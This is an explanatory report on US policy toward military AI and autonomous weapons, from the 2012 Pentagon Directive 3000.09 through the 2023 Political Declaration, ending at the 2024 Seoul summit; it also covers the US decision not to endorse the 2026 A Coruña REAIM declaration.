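# The United States' refusal to endorse the 2026 A Coruña declaration on military AI, and its policy before and after

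## The declaration the United States did not endorse, and the terms of the debate

In February 2026, delegations from 85 states met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). On 5 February, the closing day, 35 of them endorsed *Pathways to Action*, a non-binding document of 20 principles for the military use of AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States and China did not endorse it.

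The United States had endorsed the documents of both earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The summits are part of a wider discussion of military AI that began in 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Before then, governments mostly discussed autonomous weapons, and since then they have also discussed other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and logistics. The United States has unusual influence in both the older discussion of autonomous weapons and the wider one. It has the world's largest military budget and many of the leading AI companies, and its positions influence its allies' doctrine, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by two outside researchers for the Lieber Institute at West Point.

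### What a non-binding declaration does

A government that endorses a REAIM document adds its country's name to a public list of supporters. It doesn't have to ratify anything, no inspector checks its compliance, and no court can enforce the text. The drafters chose wording to reflect this, and in the version that REAIM published, the endorsing states "invite" governments, companies, universities and others to act on the principles.

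The declaration is a political statement. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the summits' outcome documents typically contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and show which concerns governments consider critical for the coming year. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, goes further and treats endorsement as a measure of how far a state supports limits on military AI. But a missing name does not always show an objection to the text. Dawn reported that, according to several attendees, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. States can also endorse a declaration after the summit. The list had grown to 45 states in *A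 Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but still did not include the United States or China.

A treaty creates legal duties, and the most relevant one here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold explains in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the CCW is a framework convention with five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a further protocol on autonomous weapons.

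A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to the states that vote on it, but it can direct the UN itself to act. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI tasked the secretary-general with gathering governments' views, and its 2025 resolution set up three days of talks in Geneva, as Bruun and colleagues describe.

National directives are binding, but only within one government. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It applies to the whole Defense Department, including the military services and combatant commands, but not to the CIA. The United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticises this gap. Foreign governments have no rights under the directive, and the United States can rewrite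 it without asking them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

Endorsing the A Coruña declaration would therefore have placed no legal duty on the United States. The decision not to endorse it matters mainly as a signal to other governments about US policy.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it, with no more input from an operator. Most participants in the international debate use a similar definition. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The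 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The operator decides to launch the drone but does not have to choose which radar it attacks.

A decision support system analyses data or recommends an action, and a human decides whether to act. Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the early phase of the Gaza war. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each one before authorising a strike, according to the Lieber Institute analysis. Because a human approved each attack, Lavender does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but in practice much of the choice of targets had moved to software. The A Coruña document covers such systems, while the long-running treaty talks concern only autonomous weapons.

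The boundary between the two categories is less firm than the definitions suggest. The Pentagon has an intermediate class, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

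A weapon's class can also depend on how the military uses it. Anduril, a US defence company, sells Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Used this way, a drone capable of autonomy is a semi-autonomous weapon, but a change of policy could make it autonomous without any change to the hardware.

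Something similar can happen to decision support. The Pentagon has made the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, the backbone of its effort to connect the services' command networks. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that software of this general type should itself count as an autonomous weapon system once it can choose targets and direct munitions without a human. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, its rules for autonomous weapons would reach well beyond drones and missiles.

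### Two standards for the human role

The US standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has been central to the US position at the UN, and the Pentagon kept it unchanged when it revised the directive in 2023, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) observed.

Strictly, this is a design requirement. Engineers must build the weapon so that people can exercise judgment, but the phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" has no formal definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not removing the ambiguity when it had the chance.

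But the same directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions off. A Senate bill would go further and require human supervision, a way to intervene and records of how the system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

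"Meaningful human control" is the stricter standard that many states want in a treaty. Its supporters argue that international humanitarian law cannot work without it. The law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions, and supporters believe a person must make those assessments. Bruun and colleagues understand the phrase to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human, but it has no agreed definition either.

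The two camps have moved somewhat closer. In 2025, most states in the Geneva talks supported the chair's proposed compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and so accepted the US point that the right degree of control depends on the circumstances. Part of the remaining dispute is whether existing law requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that it does, if only implicitly. The United States holds that control and judgment are useful guidance on how to obey the law but not legal requirements, so in its view a state may do without them as long as its attacks otherwise comply with the law.

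US delegates add that a fixed standard would hold back their forces against adversaries who accept no such limits, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. The Lavender accounts raise doubts about the accountability argument, since they suggest that human judgment can become a formality when there are many targets to review. However, the accounts concern another country's system and rules. They also raise doubts about the other side's position, because requiring a human to approve every strike would not have helped if the human had only twenty seconds to decide.

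### One ship, forty drones

A hypothetical case shows where the standards differ. A destroyer is on patrol in open water when its radar picks up forty attack drones, due to arrive within ninety seconds. Its defence system can track the drones, rank them by threat and fire on its own. The captain can have an officer approve every shot, which leaves a little over two seconds per drone, or switch the system to automatic while the officer watches, ready to stop it.

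The US standard permits the automatic mode because the captain has already exercised judgment by deciding that the attack is real and choosing when and where the system may fire. The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against saturation attacks, provided that the targets are objects and not people.

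Whether the automatic mode meets the standard of meaningful human control depends on how the standard is read. If a human must analyse and decide on each target, the automatic mode fails the standard and the ship may be lost. The Lieber Institute analysis objects that such a rigid rule could keep operators in constant manual mode against fast-moving threats. Manual mode would not provide much control anyway, because an officer with two seconds per drone can do little except accept what the screen shows. On the looser, context-appropriate reading, the automatic mode could well pass, because the sea is empty, the targets are machines, and an officer can stop the firing at any moment.

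Now suppose the ship is in a strait full of ferries and under an airport's flight path, and the captain wants to leave the system on automatic for two weeks. A treaty could set a minimum, such as a limit on how long or over what area the system may run, and the captain would have to respect it even at some risk to the ship. Under the US standard, the law of armed conflict would still protect the ferries and airliners, but the Pentagon would decide for itself how much human involvement was appropriate.

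Suppose, finally, that the ship's missiles may also search the coast for the people launching the drones. The exemption no longer applies, so the senior officials have to review the weapon, and they may approve it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In both of the harder cases, the disagreement is over whether the state that owns the weapon or an international rule should set the limit.

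### Where governments negotiate

Three forums deal with these questions, and the United States has a different amount of power in each.

- **REAIM** brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society. Each state decides for itself whether to endorse the outcome, so the A Coruña document could go ahead without Washington.
- **The CCW expert group** is where the convention's parties discuss lethal autonomous weapons, with campaigners and other observers present. It works by consensus, which means that any one country can block a result. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against, the United States among them, but in this forum a dozen is more than enough.
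- **The First Committee** of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, is open to all UN members and decides by vote. Its resolutions then go to the full Assembly, which adopted the 2025 resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, over US opposition.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits and also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, which RSIS takes as evidence that the two tracks complement each other. But some contributors to the secretary-general's report on the subject worried that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the effort. Horowitz and Kahn defend REAIM as a bridge between diplomats, who tend to focus on restrictions, and armed forces that already use AI.

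For the United States, REAIM was also the least demanding of the three, since it involved neither a treaty nor a vote. That makes it harder to tell whether the refusal in A Coruña broke with earlier US policy or continued it without the diplomacy. Washington has kept the same standard for the human role since 2012 and has long resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, which suggests continuity. But it also endorsed two earlier REAIM documents and launched its own voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, so it evidently once thought such texts were worth having.

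## 2012 to 2022: the Pentagon writes rules for itself and opposes a treaty

The United States had rules on autonomous weapons before governments began talks about them in Geneva in 2014. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense in the Obama administration, signed the rules, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, no other country had published so detailed a policy. US diplomats have defended it since the talks began.

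### How a weapon gets approved

The directive covers armed drones, guided munitions and other weapons with autonomous functions. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to most decision support software. Every weapon it covers, autonomous or semi-autonomous, must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and tries countermeasures. Engineers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking. Trained operators must be able to tell which actions the machine will perform and which they must perform themselves. Lawyers must check that the weapon is consistent with the law of war.

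Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley for one model of enemy tank and attacks any that it finds. Nobody has picked out the particular tanks beforehand, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 text, the Department of Defense would handle it as follows:

1. The Army checks whether the drone is exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided that the targets are objects and not people. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment, such as jamming. The tank-hunting drone fits none of these.
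2. The Army sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy. A working group of officials can advise on the case but doesn't decide it.
3. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that the drone will keep to the intended time and area, and that the plan for its use accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
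4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary, and the three officials decide again. By now they need test results instead of plans, as well as trained operators, a full legal review and a system for monitoring the drone in service. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
5. If the Army later wants the drone to hunt a substantially different set of targets, or gives it substantially different algorithms, it has to go through both reviews again.

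In cases of "urgent military need", any one of these senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgent need or set a date when a waiver expires. Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 text, described the clause in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) as effectively an escape from the whole approval process.

Experts disagree about how demanding the review is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called it "incredibly rigorous". But Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) described it as a simple checklist based on rules that already applied to all weapons. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive and wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster, so he has a reason to play down the burden.

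The public record doesn't show whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that none had yet needed it, and Lawfare later found no evidence that this had changed. One explanation is that the United States was not known to be developing weapons of the kind that require it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had been reviewed. Congress now requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

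### What the 2023 update changed

The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, attributed the update to changes in technology, the department and the security environment. But Horowitz told reporters that month that the update was due because Pentagon rules require the department to renew, revise or cancel its directives every ten years. He called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

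The core of the policy, including the standard for the human role, stayed the same, but the Department of Defense made several substantive changes to its 2012 text.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
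| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those located at the crewed base or ship that they defend | Also those elsewhere on a network, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| A drone with a semi-autonomous weapon loses its radio link | It must not select new targets on its own | No such clause |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on when they need a new senior review | A new review if the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
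| Waivers | The senior officials request one together, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of them may request it, and the clause makes no exception for the legal review |

Some of these changes make the policy stricter. Scharre concluded from the new limit on area that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams for an unlimited time over an unlimited area. He considered the new definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification, because it determines how much a weapon may do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

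Other changes loosen it. Under the old text, people stationed beside a defensive weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new exemptions no longer require anyone to be nearby.

The differences in the radio-link and waiver rules may matter less than they seem to. A drone designed to choose its own targets when an enemy jams its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The waiver clause no longer rules out waiving the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to review the legality of the weapons they acquire.

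Human Rights Watch objected to a new definition of "unintended engagement", the kind of error the directive is meant to prevent. The definition now refers to the use of force against people or objects that operators did not intend to target, rather than damage to them. The group feared the Pentagon would now ignore indirect harm to civilians. The full definition makes this less likely, since it still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The group also noticed the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", a word US delegates had repeatedly opposed in Geneva. An official explained the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

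### No ban, and no human in the loop

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each use of force, though many people believe it does one or the other. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz told reporters in 2023. It also never uses the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz later wrote that the omission was intentional.

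The misunderstanding began when the policy was issued. In November 2012, Duck of Minerva (2012), a blog on world politics, discussed a reading of the new directive as a promise that there would be no Skynet, the hostile machine network in the *Terminator* films. It questioned that reading because the directive's own categories included autonomous weapons that no human supervises. According to Horowitz, some senior officers also speak of a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist, and one Air Force official committed the service to "meaningful human control", which the US government opposes.

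Horowitz gives an example of what the policy allows. A commander authorises an attack in an area where the enemy has jammed communications, and a pilot launches a missile. The missile then turns on its seeker, uses a computer vision algorithm to look for a target and destroys what it identifies. Nobody can call it back after launch. In Horowitz's view, the commander and the pilot have already exercised human judgment, and they remain accountable for the result.

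He considered an autonomous tank a harder case, because it would meet far more varied targets and situations. It would probably need close human oversight and a narrow mission, but the directive does not rule it out.

The directive also places no limits on research, prototypes or experiments, since the first review comes only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. The one firm commitment to keep a human in the loop is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and it covers all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

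### Strategy and ethics under the first Trump administration

The first Trump administration kept the directive, making only administrative changes in May 2017, such as updating office titles. It then added policies on AI in general. The Pentagon launched an AI strategy on 12 February 2019, one day after a White House executive order set out a national one. The Pentagon's chief information officer presented the two as a joint effort.

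A year later, on 21 February 2020, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's use of AI:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough for their work and can audit its methods, data sources, design and documentation.
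- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These principles cover more than Directive 3000.09, because they apply to AI that recommends a target or schedules repairs as well as to AI in weapons. They are also less specific. They forbid no particular use, and the word "appropriate" again lets the department decide how much human judgment is required. Scharre noted that for three years it was unclear how the principles related to the directive. The 2023 update settled this by adding all five to the directive and applying them to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The United States soon used much of the same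 wording internationally, in its Political Declaration.

### The case against a treaty

In Geneva, US delegates argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The CCW expert group began its formal work in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, which the United States helped draft, according to the Lieber Institute analysis. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and humans cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines. Under another, states should consider how the new technology could help armed forces comply with the law, the theme of a 2018 US paper. The principles created no new legal duties, so Washington could support them without moving towards a treaty.

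Other governments wanted stricter rules. In 2021 Josh Dorosin, a State Department official in the Biden administration, told the Geneva meeting that the United States preferred "a non-binding code of conduct" and rejected a legally binding instrument, according to Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on "Killer Robots"*. New Zealand had joined the supporters of a ban two days earlier. The US proposal won little support.

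The United States explained its reasoning in detail in a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, which draws on its working papers from 2017 to 2019. Its premise is that the law binds people and states, not machines. A commander who cannot use a weapon without breaking the law may not use it, whatever algorithm it contains, just as it makes no legal difference whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. In the US view, governments should therefore clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons before looking for gaps. In 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles along these lines, which would, for example, bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians or to carry out attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible.

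The United States also argued in the submission that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Better sensors can identify targets more accurately, and a weapon can choose an aim point that destroys the target with less damage around it. An uncrewed vehicle can wait and gather more information, because no crew is at risk. If a treaty blocked such weapons, armed forces would keep using older, less accurate ones. The United States pointed to the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, which have defended ships for decades without legal controversy.

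The most persuasive part of the case is the distinction between control and judgment. An operator may control every function of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment, approving its recommendations by reflex. Automation can also carry out a person's intention better by taking control away from them. One Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. A treaty based only on control might prohibit such a system while still allowing operators to approve a weapon's recommendations by reflex.

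### The critics' answer

Critics argue that existing law is not enough. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in 2021 that fully autonomous weapons would have difficulty distinguishing combatants from civilians, as the law requires. They also objected on moral grounds to machines making life-and-death decisions at all, a concern that better sensors would not resolve. By early 2023, more than 70 countries thought a new treaty was needed to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

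The US examples do not fully answer these objections. Phalanx and Aegis shoot at missiles and aircraft, mostly in surroundings with few civilians. Their record is good evidence that this kind of weapon can be lawful, but it is little evidence about weapons that hunt people in a city. Horowitz himself wrote that it is easier to imagine proving an autonomous weapon effective against ships and planes than against individual humans.

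Human Rights Watch's proposal would not necessarily ban ship defences such as Phalanx. It would prohibit weapons that target people or that work without meaningful human control, and regulate the others. Phalanx does not target people, so whether it would be banned depends on the definition of meaningful human control, which supporters of a treaty have not yet agreed on. The US warning about lost precision is weaker against this proposal than against a broad ban.

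The critics also complain that Washington offered its own rules in place of international ones. The Pentagon can waive its own review and does not tell the public which weapons it has reviewed. The directive also permits exports of autonomous weapons under the normal procedures, and after a sale the United States no longer has sole control over how they are used. The draft articles would partly address this complaint if other states adopted them because, unlike a domestic directive, they would apply to everyone.

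Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed the United States among the states that had opposed negotiations on a treaty, along with Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

By the end of 2022, administrations of both parties had accepted detailed domestic rules while refusing binding international ones. Obama's wrote the directive, Trump's kept it and added the ethical principles, and Biden's rejected a treaty and prepared an update to the directive that left its central standard unchanged. But the code of conduct had failed, so the United States had no voluntary international alternative that many other governments supported.

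## 2023 and 2024: Washington promotes voluntary rules for military AI

The Biden administration launched its alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration, in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit. That day the United States also endorsed the summit's less detailed joint document, the Call to Action. Over the next two years it persuaded more than fifty other governments to endorse the Declaration, backed a second summit document in Seoul and supported a UN resolution on military AI. It continued to oppose negotiations on a treaty.

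### The Hague, February 2023

Around 2,000 delegates came to the two-day summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Sterling reported for Reuters in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) that the organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and that Ukraine did not attend.

The governments that endorsed the Call to Action committed to little. In its 25 points (REAIM 2023), they agreed that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with military AI, and that personnel should understand the systems they use. They invited each other to write national strategies and share lessons. In one point, they warned that a country that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind militarily, while one that adopts it before testing it properly may cause accidental harm. The text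 does not mention autonomous or nuclear weapons.

This probably made it easier for rival powers to agree. The United States and China both endorsed the document, although China's representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and should work through the United Nations. The Dutch foreign minister counted more than 60 endorsing countries (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, put the number at 57 and noted that Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were not among them.

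Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the American text. She called the US approach "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should pursue the benefits of AI while taking care to use it safely and lawfully. The text was mostly existing Pentagon policy, rewritten so that any government could adopt it. According to a Defense Department spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’*, it drew on the ethical principles of 2020, the department's AI strategy and its plan for responsible AI, Directive 3000.09 and the Nuclear Posture Review. Hoekstra thanked the United States for responding to the Call to Action with work on norms, and the Dutch hosts did not treat the American text as a rival to their own.

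### The ten measures

In November 2023, the State Department published a revised Declaration, the version that other governments endorsed. It covers all military AI, including weapons and software for payroll, promotions and intelligence analysis. Steene and Jenks (2023) explained the purpose of each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration, so their commentary is a good guide to what the drafters intended, though not an impartial one.

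1. **Principles.** States should make sure that their armed forces adopt these principles and apply them in practice.
2. **Law.** States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI in line with their own obligations under international law. They should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians. Training and procedures for reporting violations would count as further steps.
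3. **Senior oversight.** Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI whose use could have serious consequences, whether or not it is a weapon. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is the American example.
4. **Bias.** States should take active steps to minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" matters because a military may want some bias, for example in promotion software that favours air defence specialists.
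5. **Care.** The people who develop, deploy and use military AI should exercise "appropriate care".
6. **Auditing.** A state's own defence personnel should be able to understand and check the methods, data, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Outsiders get no right to inspect anything.
7. **Training.** People who use an AI system, or approve its use, should know its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to rely on it. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.
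8. **Defined uses.** Each system should have an explicit purpose, and engineers should design it for that purpose.
9. **Testing.** States should test systems rigorously throughout their service life, with stricter tests where a failure would do more damage. If a system continues to learn after deployment, they should check that its safety features still work.
10. **Safeguards.** States should reduce the risk of failures, for instance by making it possible to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. The safeguard may itself be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human controller.

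The endorsing states also promise to carry out the measures, publicly announce their endorsement, and release "appropriate information" about their progress. They agree to continue discussions among themselves, refine the measures and encourage other states to join. These efforts are not meant to affect talks in other forums.

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves each government to decide how much review, testing or care is enough. This allows a government with few lawyers and engineers to endorse the text in good faith, but it also allows a government to endorse it while intending to change nothing. The measures are most definite about procedure. A government falls short of them if it has never tested its targeting software or doesn't know what the software is for. The measures are much less definite about the use of force, and set no minimum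 time for an officer to consider a recommended target.

### From twelve measures to ten

The February version had twelve measures, listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Ten reappeared in November, most of them with changes in wording. The promise to continue discussions moved to the closing commitments, although Depp (2024) wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that the United States had dropped it.

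Only the measure on nuclear weapons disappeared completely. In February the United States had proposed that states keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wording closely followed its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. According to Depp, then a researcher at CNAS, many governments were reluctant to endorse the clause because they thought agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimise the weapons. The deletion removed what was arguably the Declaration's most concrete rule, but it did not change US nuclear policy.

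The United States also deleted its own standard for the human role in the use of force, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the central phrase of Directive 3000.09. The February measure on care had included it, but the November version kept only "appropriate care". The final text still asks for training that lets people make "context-informed judgments", and its introduction refers to a responsible human chain of command, but neither phrase sets a standard for weapons. Depp does not explain the deletion, and neither do Steene and Jenks. One plausible reason is that governments in favour of meaningful human control would have found it hard to endorse the American alternative while arguing against it in Geneva.

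Other changes also made the text easier to accept. Under the February version, states were to design their systems so that people could disengage or deactivate them, which the November version listed as one example of an appropriate safeguard. The United States removed a request that governments consider how the principles should apply to their exports of military AI.

Some of the additions strengthened the text. The November version added a warning about automation bias and a request to consider how AI could protect civilians. It also required a system's methods and data to be transparent to defence staff, whereas the February version had required only that staff be able to audit them.

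The United States revised the text because it needed other governments to endorse it. At the end of October 2023, more than eight months after the launch, the State Department had not announced any endorsements by other states, according to the American Journal of International Law article. Depp described the original as a good set of guidelines from a country speaking largely alone. He said most of the later changes came from governments haggling over individual words to reach language they could all accept.

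### Who endorsed, and when

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers in London on 1 November 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) followed on 13 November and listed 45 partner governments. They included most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, as well as Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Singapore.

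Published totals differ partly because the list was growing quickly and partly because some sources counted the United States separately. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* implies a total of 31 in early November, one fewer than Steene and Jenks reported. Vergun (2023) reported in a Pentagon news article, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, that the State Department had announced 47 endorsers, but the department's own list has 46, including the United States.

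Horowitz, then still a Pentagon official, gave a higher figure in January and said the list was "not just the usual suspects", according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024). Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine had also joined by the week before the endorsing states' first meeting, in March, according to Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024). The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) reports that another state endorsed the Declaration at the meeting.

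| Date | Endorsing states, including the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 31 or 32 | CNAS; Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | U.S. State Department |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | Vergun |
| 9 January 2024 | 51 | DefenseScoop |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | Breaking Defense |
| 20 March 2024 | 54 | University of Maryland |

Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the Declaration, gave the same total of 54 endorsing states in an interview on 4 April 2024 (Kimball and Giacomo, 2024, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*). At least 54 states had therefore endorsed the Declaration before the Biden administration left office.

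China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the countries that most worried Washington, did not join the Declaration. By March 2024, India and Israel had not endorsed it either, nor had Norway, a NATO ally, or the Philippines, where the United States hoped to base autonomous systems. Depp supported the Declaration but pointed out that if only like-minded governments join, they mostly write down a norm they already follow. To change behaviour, Washington would have to persuade states that would otherwise act differently.

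### How the process worked

US officials intended the Declaration to start regular cooperation. The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, outside Washington. The university counted 161 representatives, some attending online, from 60 countries. Forty-six of these countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

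The sessions were closed to the public, and governments sent military officers as well as diplomats. Stewart saw this as the advantage of the format, because officials could discuss practical difficulties in private. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were applying the principles. Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online guides and tools that the department had published in November 2023.

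The participants set up three working groups to continue between plenaries:

- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, dealt with defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, dealt with training, auditing and appropriate care.
- **Oversight**, led by Austria, dealt with legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

The United States took the most technical group, where it thought it had the most to contribute. Stewart said that even the measure on defined uses is easy to get wrong. A military might design a system for one purpose and later use it in a different setting without adapting it, so the original tests no longer show whether it is safe.

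The process was also supposed to help countries with less experience. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that smaller groups of states could hold workshops, exchanges and wargames, then report to an annual plenary. Governments that had not yet bought much military AI could develop their policies before buying more. The official said that preparing for the first meeting had itself been useful, since each government had to work out which of its agencies was responsible for the subject.

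The meetings produced contacts, training material and plans, but it is hard to tell how much they changed military practice because the Declaration did not require states to publish comparable reports on what they had done. The groups also had little time, since the process stopped when the Trump administration took office in 2025, the year the second plenary was due, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

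### Seoul and the return of the nuclear clause

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Of the 96 countries that took part, 61, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint for Action, according to a Korea Herald report carried by Daum as *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

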